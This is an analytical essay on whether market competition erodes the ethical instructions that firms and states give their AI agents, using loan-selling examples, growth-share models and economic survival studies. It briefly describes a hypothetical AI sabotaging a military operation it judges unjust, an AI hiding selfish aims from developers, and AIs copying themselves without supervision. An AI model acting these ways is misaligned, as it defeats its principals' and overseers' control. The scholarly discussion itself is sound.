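# Competitive selection against principals who instruct their AI to act ethically

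## The claim that competition undoes ethical instructions to AI

An AI agent is a program that carries out work on someone's behalf, such as answering customers, negotiating prices or sorting intelligence reports. Its principal is the person, firm or state whose instructions it follows. Economists use the word "principal" for anyone who hands a task to somebody else. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) applies their principal-agent framework to AI, and describes trouble as arising when the AI's objective is badly specified or when the AI and its principal hold different information. Even without either problem, when a principal gives clear instructions to behave ethically and the AI follows them faithfully, rivals with fewer scruples may outgrow that principal or push it into changing the instructions.

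The erosion claim is the prediction that competition gradually reduces the share of AI activity directed by principals who want ethical conduct. If the claim is right, an AI that faithfully serves its principal offers less protection than it appears to when most principals mean well.

### A lender that wants honest sales

A hypothetical consumer lender uses an AI agent to sell loans and instructs it to sell honestly. An applicant wants to borrow $10,000 at 12 percent a year and asks for a lower monthly payment. The agent can offer a six-year loan instead of a three-year one, which cuts the payment from about $332 to about $196. The longer term also raises the total interest from roughly $1,960 to $4,080, which an honest agent would mention even though the applicant hasn't asked about it.

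The lender's agent might mention the extra interest for either of two reasons. The first is that it is trying to do what the lender wants and has concluded that this is what the lender means by "honestly". In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that an AI is aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He called this property intent alignment in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research. The definition concerns motive, so an aligned AI can still make mistakes. An AI that buys apples because it believes H likes them is aligned even if H prefers oranges. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) explains that such an AI needs something like a hypothesis about what H wants, and acts on it.

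The other reason is moral. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an AI might align with, ranging from literal instructions to values. An AI aligned with values does "what it morally ought to do", by the standard of some individual or society. From here on, "value-aligned" describes an AI that acts on good values, whoever instructs it. A value-aligned agent mentions the interest because it would be wrong not to tell the applicant.

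The applicant hears the same thing from both agents. The convergence claim, which generalises from cases like this one, is that the two kinds of alignment produce the same conduct when principals want their AI to act ethically. This covers more cases than a list of rules would, because an instruction can refer to values directly. Gabriel's example is telling an agent to do what is best for everyone. An intent-aligned agent with that instruction has to do a good deal of moral reasoning, including about cases its principal never considered. But the two agents' conduct matches only to the extent that the principal's ethics are sound. The lender may think it honest to sell a fully explained loan to someone who will probably default on it, while a value-aligned agent might refuse to sell it.

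The two agents differ more if the lender stops wanting honest sales. Suppose a rival's agents win applicants by quoting only the monthly payment, and the lender responds by instructing its agent to answer questions truthfully but volunteer nothing. The intent-aligned agent then stops mentioning about $2,100 of extra interest, yet it is as aligned as it was before. The value-aligned agent keeps mentioning the interest or declines the work. The two agents therefore behave similarly only while the lender wants honest sales, and the erosion claim is about how long the lender will keep wanting them under competition.

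### Five premises

In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020) extended the familiar fear that developers in a race will cut corners on safety to any human value that trades off against competitive performance. He argued that intense competition gives decision makers a reason to sacrifice such values, and called the result value erosion. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied similar reasoning to the limits that companies put on their AI agents. He expected some companies to tell their agents never to break the law and others to tell theirs only not to get caught. He expected the second kind of agent to do better and firms to copy it.

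A few definitions make the argument easier to state. An ethical constraint is an instruction or built-in limit that stops an AI from taking an action its principal would otherwise gain from. Constrained principals impose such limits beyond what the law enforces, and unconstrained principals do not. The cost of constraint is the profit, speed or power that a principal gives up because its AI is constrained, minus whatever the constraint earns. The erosion claim then follows from five premises:

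1. Principals differ in how far they constrain their AI.
2. Ethical constraints are costly on balance.
3. The cost reduces the principal's growth, survival or influence.
4. New constraints do not appear as fast as old ones disappear.
5. No outside force cancels the cost.

The list loosely follows the conditions for natural selection that Hendrycks takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others.

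**Principals differ.** Competition cannot favour unconstrained principals over constrained ones if all principals are under the same constraints. That could happen if all lenders rented their agents from the same few developers and those developers built in the same limits. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* describes something close to this as likely for very powerful AI, with a handful of leading companies that copy one another, or perhaps a single leader. Hendrycks expects users to adapt many agents to different tasks, which would produce plenty of variation. Even with a single developer, principals could give their agents different instructions wherever the developer leaves the choice to them.

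**Constraints put an agent at a disadvantage.** Hendrycks gives the simplest reason to expect this. An agent willing to break the law can do whatever a law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law when that would be advantageous, so it should do at least as well. This argument holds as long as everyone else treats the two agents alike, but they may not. An applicant who knows that a lender's agent must disclose total interest has a reason to choose that lender and to return for the next loan. If such gains match what the agent loses by obeying the constraint, the premise is false. The premise also matters little for constraints that rarely affect what an agent does. Forethought notes, for example, that constitutional crises are too rare for market pressure to directly shape how an AI behaves in one.

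Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption gives another reason to doubt that ethical instructions put a principal at a disadvantage. It holds that an ethical actor can copy any plan that lets a selfish actor with similar resources gain influence, and then put the proceeds to better use. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* lists reasons for caution, including that people find it easier to coordinate around simple goals and to build institutions for goals that are easy to check. The lender faces a simpler limit, which is that copying works only when principals differ in their ends and not in the methods they allow. A lender that plans to give its profits to charity can copy a rival's misleading sales pitch, but not if it has forbidden misleading pitches.

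A constraint can even make its users better off and still leave them behind others. The economists Ao and Wu (2026) show this in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each player sends an AI agent that either can only cooperate or leaves the choice to its user, and the other side can see which kind it is. Some players are selfish and care only about what they earn. The rest are conditional cooperators, who are glad to cooperate with anyone who does the same. In the paper's illustrative numbers, mutual cooperation earns each player 3, mutual defection earns each 1, and a defector facing a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0.

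Suppose 40 percent of the players are conditional cooperators. Without AI they cannot recognise one another, so everyone defects and earns 1. Once the constrained agent is available, by the model's formulas, 70 percent of the conditional cooperators adopt it, and the average for all conditional cooperators rises to about 1.3. Selfish players gain more, averaging about 2.1, because they exploit agents that cannot defect. In Ao and Wu's model the higher-earning type spreads, so conditional cooperators become rarer until they make up a sixth of the population, when nobody chooses the constrained agent any more. The premise about cost is therefore best read as a comparison with rivals, since a principal can earn more than before and still lose ground to them.

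In the same model, if players can refuse a match after seeing the other side's agent, there is an equilibrium in which everyone, including selfish players, adopts the constrained agent and refuses to match with anyone without one. All players then earn the same, so there is no selection against conditional cooperators. Ao and Wu also find other equilibria in which selfish players keep their advantage, so the right to refuse does not guarantee equal earnings.

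**The disadvantage reduces later influence.** This happens only when it affects whatever lets a principal direct more AI activity later. A firm loses market share and capital. The honest lender earns less per applicant, so it has less profit to lend out again, and investors may want better terms before they supply more. A state loses power relative to other states. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two ways this could happen: newly valuable resources may go to whoever is most willing to grab them first, and a group that values many lives, including those of its own members, cannot credibly threaten to destroy them, so only callous groups can use such threats for extortion. An individual loses income and position. A sales manager whose agent talks applicants out of bad loans may miss a bonus and later a promotion, and the person promoted instead will write the instructions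 for the whole department.

Some principals can keep acting ethically despite the competitive disadvantage. Owners may accept lower returns, and a dominant firm, or a state far ahead of its rivals, can give up some of its lead. The market selection hypothesis, which says that competition leaves only firms that act as if they maximised profit, implies that ordinary firms cannot do this for long. Forethought is less sure that markets are so strict, because companies with very different cultures succeed side by side. If AI advances fast enough, markets may also not have time to eliminate choices that make only a small or moderate difference to profit.

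The erosion claim holds only if ethical constraints are lost faster than they are replaced. People who dislike how existing lenders sell may start their own, and a new manager or minister may have a stricter conscience than the last. Ao and Wu's model leaves out this kind of replacement, so nothing in it offsets the losses. If firms copy whatever succeeded last year, as Hendrycks expects, a constraint that successful firms have dropped will tend to stay dropped. But Forethought thinks public expectations could settle in more than one way. People used to AI with ethical commitments might be horrified by an AI that helps with unethical work, and developers would then build AI to meet that expectation.

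**Nothing outside the competition cancels the cost of acting ethically.** An enforced law that makes every lender disclose total interest removes the honest lender's disadvantage on that point. Courts can make a dishonest lender pay for the harm it does, and insurers can charge it more. Neither does much to deter a judgment-proof firm, one whose assets are too small to pay for the harm it may cause. Hendrycks concedes that economic and global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competitive struggle and thwart selection. A weaker measure, such as a fine that takes back half the gain from dishonest selling, would slow the erosion without stopping it.

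If all five premises hold, the share of AI activity that is constrained falls, but the premises do not determine how fast it falls or where it stops. In Ao and Wu's model, the use of constrained AI dies out even though a sixth of the population would still like to cooperate, so a low share of ethical conduct does not necessarily mean that few people want it.

### Selection, conversion and leakage

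Three processes can cause the fall. Selection is change in a population because some members grow, survive or gain influence faster than others. The honest lenders end up writing a smaller share of the loans, even though no lender changes its mind. Conversion is change that happens because members alter their own conduct, here by dropping or adopting constraints, as the lender did when it rewrote its instruction. Dafoe described both in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. He said that when one group gains an advantage by using a technology, the pressure eventually reaches all the others, and they either adopt it too or lose their resources to the fitter group.

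Leakage is unethical work that a constraint moves to another agent or firm instead of preventing. The lender might instruct its own agent to act ethically but pay an outside broker, whose agent has no such instruction, to find and persuade applicants. Leakage can also happen without planning, when the honest agent warns an applicant off a loan and the applicant takes the same loan from a competitor. That possibility strengthens the replacement argument, which is that refusing an unethical trade is pointless because someone else will make it.

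Selection is slower than conversion because it needs real losses and enough time for them to add up. Conversion needs only the expectation of losses, which may be mistaken. It is also easier when the seller is an intent-aligned agent, because the lender only has to edit a sentence, whereas a firm with human sales staff has to retrain people, some of whom may object. Restoring the sentence is just as easy, so lenders could return to honest instructions if conditions changed. Leakage is the hardest of the three to see from outside, because the number of lenders with honest instructions can hold steady while a growing share of the selling happens elsewhere.

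A value-aligned agent would block one form of conversion, because the lender could no longer make it sell dishonestly by rewording an instruction. But the lender could still lose market share or replace the agent with a more obedient one. Forethought imagines a military case in which an AI of good character concludes that an operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president accuses the company that made the AI of building a dangerous, ideological weapon, and a competitor's model that simply follows instructions replaces it.

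## How a cost of ethics turns into lost ground

Suppose lenders whose agents must sell honestly make 90 percent of all consumer loans, but their lending grows slightly more slowly each year than less scrupulous rivals' lending. If nothing else changes, they will eventually lose their majority. Whether that takes a decade or a century depends on the gap in growth.

### A model of shares

Let x be the share of AI activity that constrained principals direct, and let s be the amount by which their yearly growth rate falls short of everyone else's. The odds, x/(1 − x), are the amount of constrained activity divided by the amount of unconstrained activity. Because the unconstrained amount grows faster by s, the odds shrink by the factor e^(−st) over t years, whether the market as a whole is growing or shrinking. In terms of the share itself:

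dx/dt = −s x(1 − x)

A share of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1, and a share of 50 percent means even odds, so falling from 90 to 50 percent takes (ln 9)/s years, or about 110 years when s is 2 percent and 11 years when s is 20 percent. With a 2 percent gap, the honest lenders lose less than 0.2 of a percentage point in the first year, because their rivals are still too small to take much business. At that gap, rivals who start with one loan in a thousand need about 345 years to reach half the market. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves a similar result for populations of AI agents, showing that natural selection on its own can take arbitrarily long when the type it favours starts out rare.

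The gap s depends on the cost of constraint but does not equal it. A lender that earns 10 percent a year on its capital and reinvests all its profit grows by 10 percent. If honesty costs it a fifth of that profit, it grows by 8 percent, and s is 2 percent. Losing a fifth of profit would make s 20 percent only if rivals were growing by 100 percent a year, a pace for new markets rather than established lending.

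The gap may also change as competition continues. In Ao and Wu's game, for example, the selfish players' advantage shrinks as the agents they can exploit become rarer.

### How strong a counterweight has to be

Some principals move in the other direction and take up constraints. If a fraction m of unconstrained activity comes under constraint each year, the model becomes:

dx/dt = (1 − x)(m − s x)

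The constrained principals' share now settles at m/s when m is smaller than s. With m at 5 percent and s at 20 percent, they end up with a quarter of the market, whether they began with 10 percent of it or 90 percent. If m is at least as large as s, they end up with all of it. To hold a 90 percent share, they need m to be nine-tenths of s, which is 1.8 percent a year when s is 2 percent and 18 percent a year when s is 20 percent.

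Reducing the cost of ethics and encouraging adoption therefore work best together. A fine that takes back half the gain from dishonest selling roughly halves s. If nobody is adopting constraints, halving s only doubles the time that constrained principals take to decline. If adoption continues at 5 percent a year, halving s from 20 to 10 percent raises their final share from a quarter to a half.

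A rare disaster can also outweigh a steady advantage. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models many copies of one agent that choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. In each generation the environment rewards only one of these choices, the same one for every copy, and copies that chose the other leave no successors. If the environment rewards the task 80 percent of the time, a single copy is most likely to succeed if it always chooses the task. But if every copy does so, the population dies out the first time the environment rewards obeying the rule. The population grows fastest when 20 percent of its copies obey the rule.

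Firms rarely face such all-or-nothing outcomes, but similar arithmetic applies to smaller losses. Suppose dishonest lenders grow 2 percent a year faster than honest ones, but a scandal halves their business once every 20 years. The scandals reduce their growth by about 3.5 percent a year on average, so the honest lenders gain ground. If the dishonest lenders' advantage were 20 percent a year, such scandals would have to happen about every three and a half years to keep market shares level.

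### Selection and conversion

Principals can drop constraints as well as adopt them. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, separates such changes of conduct from the effects of unequal growth. Let z be the fraction of a firm's AI activity that is under constraint, and let w be the factor by which the firm's activity grows over the year. A bar marks an average across firms, with larger firms counting for more:

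Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

The first term is selection. It is negative when the more constrained firms grow more slowly. The second is conversion, with more weight on firms that grew. Two hypothetical lenders illustrate the split:

| | Lending at start | Lending after a year | Sold honestly at start | Sold honestly after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | $100 million | $110 million | 90% | 70% |
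| Lender B | $100 million | $130 million | 10% | 10% |
| Both | $200 million | $240 million | 50% | 37.5% |

The honest share of all lending falls by 12.5 percentage points. If lender A had kept selling 90 percent of its loans honestly, the share would have fallen only to 46.7 percent, so selection accounts for 3.3 points. Conversion accounts for the other 9.2, even though only one firm changed its conduct and the gap in growth was large. The equation divides the fall into these two parts but doesn't explain why lender A changed. If A loosened its instructions because it saw B growing faster, competition caused both parts.

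Conversion can far outpace selection, because a lender can rewrite its agent's instructions or replace the model in a day. If constrained lenders hold 90 percent of the market and one of them, with 30 percent of the market, deletes its instruction, the constrained share immediately drops to 60 percent. Selection would take about 90 years to do the same with a 2 percent gap in annual growth. Many firms could convert at once if they rent their agents from the same developer and it loosens a default.

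If conversion happens steadily, it also matters more in the long run than a gap in growth. Suppose that each year 15 percent of constrained activity loses its constraints and 5 percent of unconstrained activity gains them. The constrained share then settles at 25 percent even with no gap in growth. A 2 percent gap lowers it only to about 23 percent.

A firm can become dishonest without deciding to. Lo and Zhao compare natural selection with two processes that are faster when agents learn well enough. In one, agents pass on what they have learned to their successors, so adaptation no longer depends on a rare type spreading. In the other, agents also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best. But if the test for "best" is wrong, generating more variants leads the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, even as their measured performance improves. A lender that tries fifty sales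 scripts a week and keeps the one that sells the most could stop selling honestly in this way.

### From Moloch to selfish AI

The fear that competition strips away whatever does not help anyone compete is older than AI agents. Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes "multipolar traps", in which each competitor can get ahead by giving up something that all of them value. Once one does, the others must follow or be driven out. Those who follow end up in the same relative position as before, without the thing they gave up.

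Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blog reply to Alexander, argues that he is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are 100 percent selfish, when 95 percent selfishness would be enough to change the outcome. The share model supports this argument when ethics slows growth only slightly, since a small flow of adoption can offset a small gap in growth. It gives the argument less support when the gap is large.

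In 2023, Hendrycks made a Darwinian version of this argument about the AIs themselves. He expects the most influential AIs to be selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that competition could make natural selection a dominant force in AI development. Evolution could also be quick, because its speed depends on the number of generations and an AI generation might last minutes. He doubts that the mechanisms behind cooperation in nature would protect people. Reciprocity would last only while people had something to offer AIs, and AIs that favoured their kin would favour other AIs.

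The erosion claim needs much less than this, because an agent can sell dishonestly without having any drives of its own.

### Domestication, and breeders who compete

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the same conditions, and breeders have made many breeds meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from reproducing. They argue that AI resembles a domesticated species because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release. Its traits should therefore depend on what those people look for, and developers can weed out selfishness or deceit if they look for signs of it.

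Boudry and Friederich concede that a domesticated AI is not necessarily a safe one, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and a military could develop lethal AI while keeping full control of its reproduction. They also concede that an AI that was already somewhat selfish, and understood how people were selecting it, might hide its aims. But they know of no compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. They do agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if superintelligent AIs went feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources.

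Boudry and Friederich also ask whether competition between companies could produce dangerous AI that no company wants. Their counterexamples are aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer despite economic competition. Airlines that neglect safety risk their reputations, and Pan Am's bankruptcy was partly due to security failures revealed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. They say this requires consumer preferences, regulation and liability to reward safety. In the share model, these forces bring s close to zero or make it negative. But they work less well when customers cannot see the harm. Air passengers hear about crashes, but a borrower may never learn that a longer loan costs an extra $2,100. That borrower has no reason to avoid the lender that hid it.

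The domestication reply therefore works better against Hendrycks's prediction of selfish AI than against the erosion claim. A domesticated agent does what its breeder wants, but competition also affects which breeders stay in business and what they come to want. A lender can control every copy of its agents and still select them for sales alone, because it fears losing customers to a rival that does so. Hendrycks makes a similar point in an appendix, where he declines to separate artificial from natural selection because people under competitive pressure mostly select whatever keeps them competitive. Boudry and Friederich are right that the distinction matters for whether AIs develop drives of their own, but it matters much less for whether AIs sell honestly.

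*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when profit determines which instructions survive. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic questions. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions an agent receives before any task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

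In one version of the market, agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they produced. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent, and surviving prompts told agents to answer in silence and show no reasoning. In another version, tokens were free but a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. The agents never learned the payment rules and received no feedback, so they could not have been scheming. When the researchers removed agents at random instead, accuracy drifted upwards, so rewording alone does not explain the fall in accuracy.

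The pressure in the token market was extreme, since the average agent began by spending about 309 units to earn 100, which would bankrupt it within five rounds. Accuracy at arithmetic is also not an ethical constraint. Still, the token market destroyed a standard it never penalised, only because meeting that standard used up something that cost money. Honest selling could disappear in the same way if explaining a loan properly takes longer and nobody pays for the explanation.

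The biologists and AI researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish breeder settings, where people control which AIs reproduce, from open ecosystems, where AIs evolve without human control. Boudry responded in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which counts selection among system prompts as domestication when people set the benchmarks and control which versions reproduce. A firm that keeps its most profitable prompts is a breeder by that standard, even if its agents become less honest every month. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry note in their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that he agrees uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but disputes how close it is. Rana and Singh, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), want regulators to have a measurable threshold for when a deployment can evolve enough to need controls. The erosion claim does not depend on where that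 threshold lies, because ethical instructions could disappear while people remain in full control of every AI.

Breeders must also put effort into selecting for good conduct. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) considers failures that can disable many copies of an AI at once, after which people can choose which systems to restore. If people restore helpful systems first, selection can favour helpful AI, even when being helpful somewhat slows its own growth. But telling which systems are helpful takes effort, and if everyone benefits equally from better AI, selection favours people who leave that effort to others. The practice can survive if those who make the effort gain something extra and enough people already follow it. A lender that pays to test its agents for honesty faces the same problem if the tests raise applicants' trust in all AI lenders equally.

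## When markets eliminate firms that do not maximize profit

A firm that sacrifices profit to act ethically may grow more slowly than its rivals without necessarily going out of business. According to the market selection hypothesis, only firms that act as if they maximised profit survive, so a firm that gives up profit will eventually disappear. Economists have built several models to test the hypothesis, and whether it holds depends mostly on where a firm gets its capital and how easily its most profitable rivals can expand.

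### From positive profit to maximum profit

The debate began with surveys around 1940 showing that many businesses set prices by routine, without the calculations that textbooks assumed. According to HET Website's *The Maximization Debates*, the economist Roy Harrod suggested in 1939 that better routines might still spread, as useful mutations do in nature.

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, developed the idea with an example in which thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict that only the travellers on that road will keep going, even though none of them planned well. Firms that happen to do something profitable likewise stay in business, whatever their reasons. But Alchian required only that a firm make some profit, not the maximum, and it can do this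 by being better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf".

Milton Friedman made a stronger version of the argument in 1953. He argued that firms whose behaviour is consistent with maximising returns gain the resources to expand, while other firms lose resources and survive only if outsiders keep supplying more. He concluded that economists could assume that firms maximise profit. Many later writers credited this thesis to Alchian as well. Kay (1995), in *Alchian and 'the Alchian thesis'*, points out that Alchian had carefully rejected it, and blames the mistake on readers who accepted Friedman's account of Alchian's earlier paper.

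If a lender earns 9 percent on its capital by selling honestly while a rival earns 10 percent by selling dishonestly, the honest lender survives under Alchian's version of the selection argument but not under Friedman's.

Under some conditions the two tests become the same. *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* (Luo, 2009) models an industry that one new firm enters in every period. Each firm produces a random amount and leaves when its accumulated profits turn negative. If firms are tiny relative to the market and entry is cheap, newcomers push prices down until a firm can cover its costs only by producing the most profitable amount with the best technology and the most favourable demand. No firm tries to maximise profit, but only those that happen to do so survive in the long run.

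Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that if selection is the reason to believe in profit maximisation, economists should model the selection itself, because it leads to maximisation only in certain circumstances. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) recounts Sidney Winter's argument that profit maximisers' retained earnings grow fastest. A model he built with Richard Nelson confirmed this for the case where prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology. But Nelson and Winter also noted that market conditions can change which way of doing business is most profitable, and firms change those conditions as they grow. For example, honest selling might lose a lender business while applicants trust everyone, but win it business once dishonest lenders are common enough to make applicants wary.

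### Firms that grow from their own profits

In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) took up Koopmans's challenge. In their basic model, each owner has one firm and can neither borrow nor sell shares, so the firm's only capital is the revenue its owner leaves in it. Owners foresee prices correctly, outcomes don't depend on luck, and a firm that doubles its inputs doubles its output. Firms follow fixed decision rules, which may or may not maximise profit.

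A firm's survival depends on its return and its owner's patience. Let R be what a dollar invested in the firm brings back after a period, such as 1.10 for a 10 percent return. Let β be the weight the owner gives to consumption next period relative to consumption now. Roughly speaking, a firm's share of all capital falls to zero if its β × R is persistently lower than a competitor's. Among equally patient owners, a profit maximiser therefore drives out anyone who keeps earning less. But a more patient owner can make up for a lower return by reinvesting more.

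Suppose two lenders start with $100 million each. The profit maximiser earns 10 percent a year and pays 2 points of that to its owners, so it grows by 8 percent. The ethical lender earns 9 percent but reinvests all of it, so it grows by 9 percent. After 50 years the maximiser has about $4.7 billion and the ethical lender about $7.4 billion. The ethical lender grows faster as long as honesty lowers its return by fewer points than it saves by paying out less.

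This advantage comes from patience, not honesty. If the maximiser's owners also stopped taking money out, their firm would grow by 10 percent and outgrow the ethical firm. Ethical firms therefore have this advantage only if their owners tend to be more patient. Some may be, but nothing in the model makes them so.

In Blume and Easley's model, being the only producer of some good also protects a firm. As the firm shrinks, its product becomes scarce and the price rises until the firm is profitable again. An honest lender would have some of this protection if enough borrowers regarded an honest loan as a different product and could tell which loans were honest.

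Even when selection favours profit maximisers, the market may not settle into the efficient equilibrium of economics textbooks. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, people want to use two goods together, and each of two firms mainly makes one of them. When the first firm grows too large, it produces so much that the price of its good collapses and it takes a loss. The second firm then grows too large in turn. If the goods are poor enough substitutes for each other, these swings never die down.

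Two less efficient firms with a more balanced output can then drive out both of the efficient ones. In simulations with only the inefficient firms present, an efficient newcomer lost its capital even if it started with a third of all capital. So a firm can lose out to less efficient rivals just because prices repeatedly turn unfavorable at the wrong times.

### Reserves, risk and spite

Real firms also face bad luck, which reverses the hypothesis in the model from *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999). A firm in this model has random earnings that are positive on average, and it fails if its capital runs out. Its manager decides how much to pay out and when. The paper defines profit maximisation as maximising the expected value of all these payments, with later payments counting for less.

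A manager who maximizes the value of payouts to the owners is certain to bankrupt the firm eventually. Capital kept in the firm protects it against losses, but each extra dollar adds less protection than the one before. Above some fixed level, the owners gain more from a dollar paid out than from one kept in the firm, so the manager pays out everything above that level. Reserves therefore never exceed it, and a long enough run of losses eventually uses them up. The expected time until this happens is finite.

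A more cautious firm may survive forever. If average yearly earnings are m, their variance is s, initial capital is y and the firm pays out a steady amount w that is less than m, then:

P(the firm never fails) = 1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s)

Suppose a lender earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $10 million, and pays its owners $8 million a year. With $30 million in reserve, it has about a 70 percent chance of never failing, and with $60 million, about 91 percent. If honesty lowers average earnings to $9 million and the payout doesn't change, the lender with $30 million has only a 45 percent chance. The owners can bring that back to 70 percent by cutting their payout to $7 million.

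Dutta and Radner then let similar groups of new firms enter every year. Profit maximisers keep arriving and failing, while firms that will never fail accumulate. After a long time, almost none of the surviving firms maximise profit, provided that some cautious firms can raise money to begin with. The survivors all have large reserves, which a dishonest lender can build as easily as an honest one. Ethical firms can therefore survive in this model, but it does not favour them. The model also omits competition for customers.

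Market power gives firms another way to outlast a profit maximiser. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that a firm may improve its chances of survival relative to its competitors by giving up some profit if this hurts them more. A large lender might spend $1 million on advertisements that expose the hidden interest in rivals' loans and cost those rivals $3 million in profit. That would be spite in Schaffer's sense, even though borrowers benefit. But a ruthless lender could also use a price war or false rumours, so an ethical one would have fewer ways to hurt its rivals. None of these methods would work for firms too small to affect their competitors.

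### Outside capital and takeovers

The ethical lender in the earlier example grew faster because both firms used only their own money. Now suppose each borrows as much as it already has, at 8 percent interest. The maximiser earns $20 million on $200 million and pays $8 million in interest, leaving a profit of 12 percent on its own capital. It pays out 2 points of that and grows by 10 percent. The ethical lender earns $18 million, keeps the $10 million left after interest, and also grows by 10 percent, so it no longer grows faster than the maximiser.

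If each lender borrows twice its own capital, the maximiser grows by 12 percent and the ethical lender by 11. Honesty costs the ethical lender a point of return on every dollar it lends, including borrowed dollars, while its gain from reinvesting stays at 2 points. Since lenders commonly borrow several times their own capital, patience alone probably won't keep an honest lender in business.

Investors can also refuse to fund an ethical firm. When Blume and Easley added a capital market in which everyone forecasts correctly, money went only to firms offering the highest return, and the others never opened. Inferior firms can still get funding if some investors make mistakes. In one example, one investor kept putting an eighth of his savings into an inferior firm, while the other forecast the prices that would hold if everyone were rational. The first investor was driven out only if the second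 began with more than 99.9 percent of the wealth.

Dutta and Radner's capital market leaves more room for firms that do not maximize profit, because the best firms can absorb only a limited amount of money. If investors require 8 percent and a lender could earn 10 percent by selling dishonestly, it can sell honestly, earn 9 percent and still pay them. Their result fails only if others can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, since investors would then never accept a lower return. AI agents may bring some markets closer to that condition. A sales script that works for one rented agent could work for a thousand, and a competitor might need only days to copy it.

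A takeover can end honest selling even at a financially healthy lender. An investor who requires a 10 percent return would pay about $90 million for a lender that reliably earns $9 million a year. If dishonest selling would raise earnings to $10 million, the investor would pay $100 million. A buyer could therefore gain at most $10 million by changing the instruction, and a takeover is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. Dutta and Radner did not model takeovers, but they note that the costs include buying a large block of shares, fighting for shareholders' votes and losing the current management's know-how. They expect that the threat of even a fairly expensive takeover could discipline managers.

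### What happened to employers who discriminated

Few studies follow firms that forgo profit for ethical reasons, but economists have studied employers who forgo it out of prejudice. In Gary Becker's theory, an employer who dislikes hiring women maximises profit minus a penalty for each woman on the staff. Such an employer hires men even when women would do the same work for less. Becker predicted that competition would remove these employers under certain conditions. Their motive is very different from an honest lender's, but both give up profit that their competitors keep.

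Weber and Zulehner (2009), in *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, tested the prediction on 29,935 new Austrian firms, which had 11 employees on average after a year. They compared each firm's share of women with its industry's average and tracked how long the firm survived. The median survival time was a little over six years. The quarter of firms with the lowest shares closed about 18 months earlier than firms in the middle. Firms in the middle lasted as long as those with the highest shares, so hiring few women seems to have shortened survival only for the most extreme firms.

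Firms that began with few women and survived also tended to hire more of them later. Competition therefore appears to have eliminated some firms and changed how others hired, although some survivors may instead have hired more women because they learned that women were better workers than they had assumed.

The study has no data on profits, and a low share of women is an imperfect sign of prejudice. A firm might hire few women because of the kind of work it does, and that work might also be riskier. To check this, Weber and Zulehner used changes in the share of women among all new hires in the same region and industry, which a single small firm can hardly influence. The estimates were similar in size but less precise.

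Larger American manufacturers faced much less pressure. Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske (1998), in *Market Forces and Sex Discrimination*, matched workers' census records to about 3,000 factories. Among the quarter of factories with the largest shares of their industry's output, those with 10 percentage points more women in their workforce had profit rates 1.6 points higher on average. The study found no clear relationship among the other factories. Becker's theory predicts this pattern if only employers with market power can afford to discriminate.

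Yet Hellerstein and colleagues found no sign that the factories that gave up this profit grew more slowly over the following five years, or that less prejudiced owners bought them out. Five years is a short time for such a test. A one-percentage-point difference in annual growth would make one factory only about 5 percent smaller than another, which is easy to miss among everything else that affects growth. Still, the study shows that firms with market power can act for years on a preference that lowers their profit.

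Becker also considered employers who favour men because they enjoy employing them, rather than because they dislike employing women. Hellerstein and colleagues explain that takeovers would not remove these employers, although competition for customers still might. Takeovers probably fail because such an employer would lose that enjoyment by selling the firm and would want compensation for it. The same distinction applies to ethical owners. An owner who only wants to avoid taking part in dishonest sales can accept a high offer and leave, but one who values having an honest lender in the market will refuse unless the offer also makes up for losing it.

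### Inefficient firms and foundation owners

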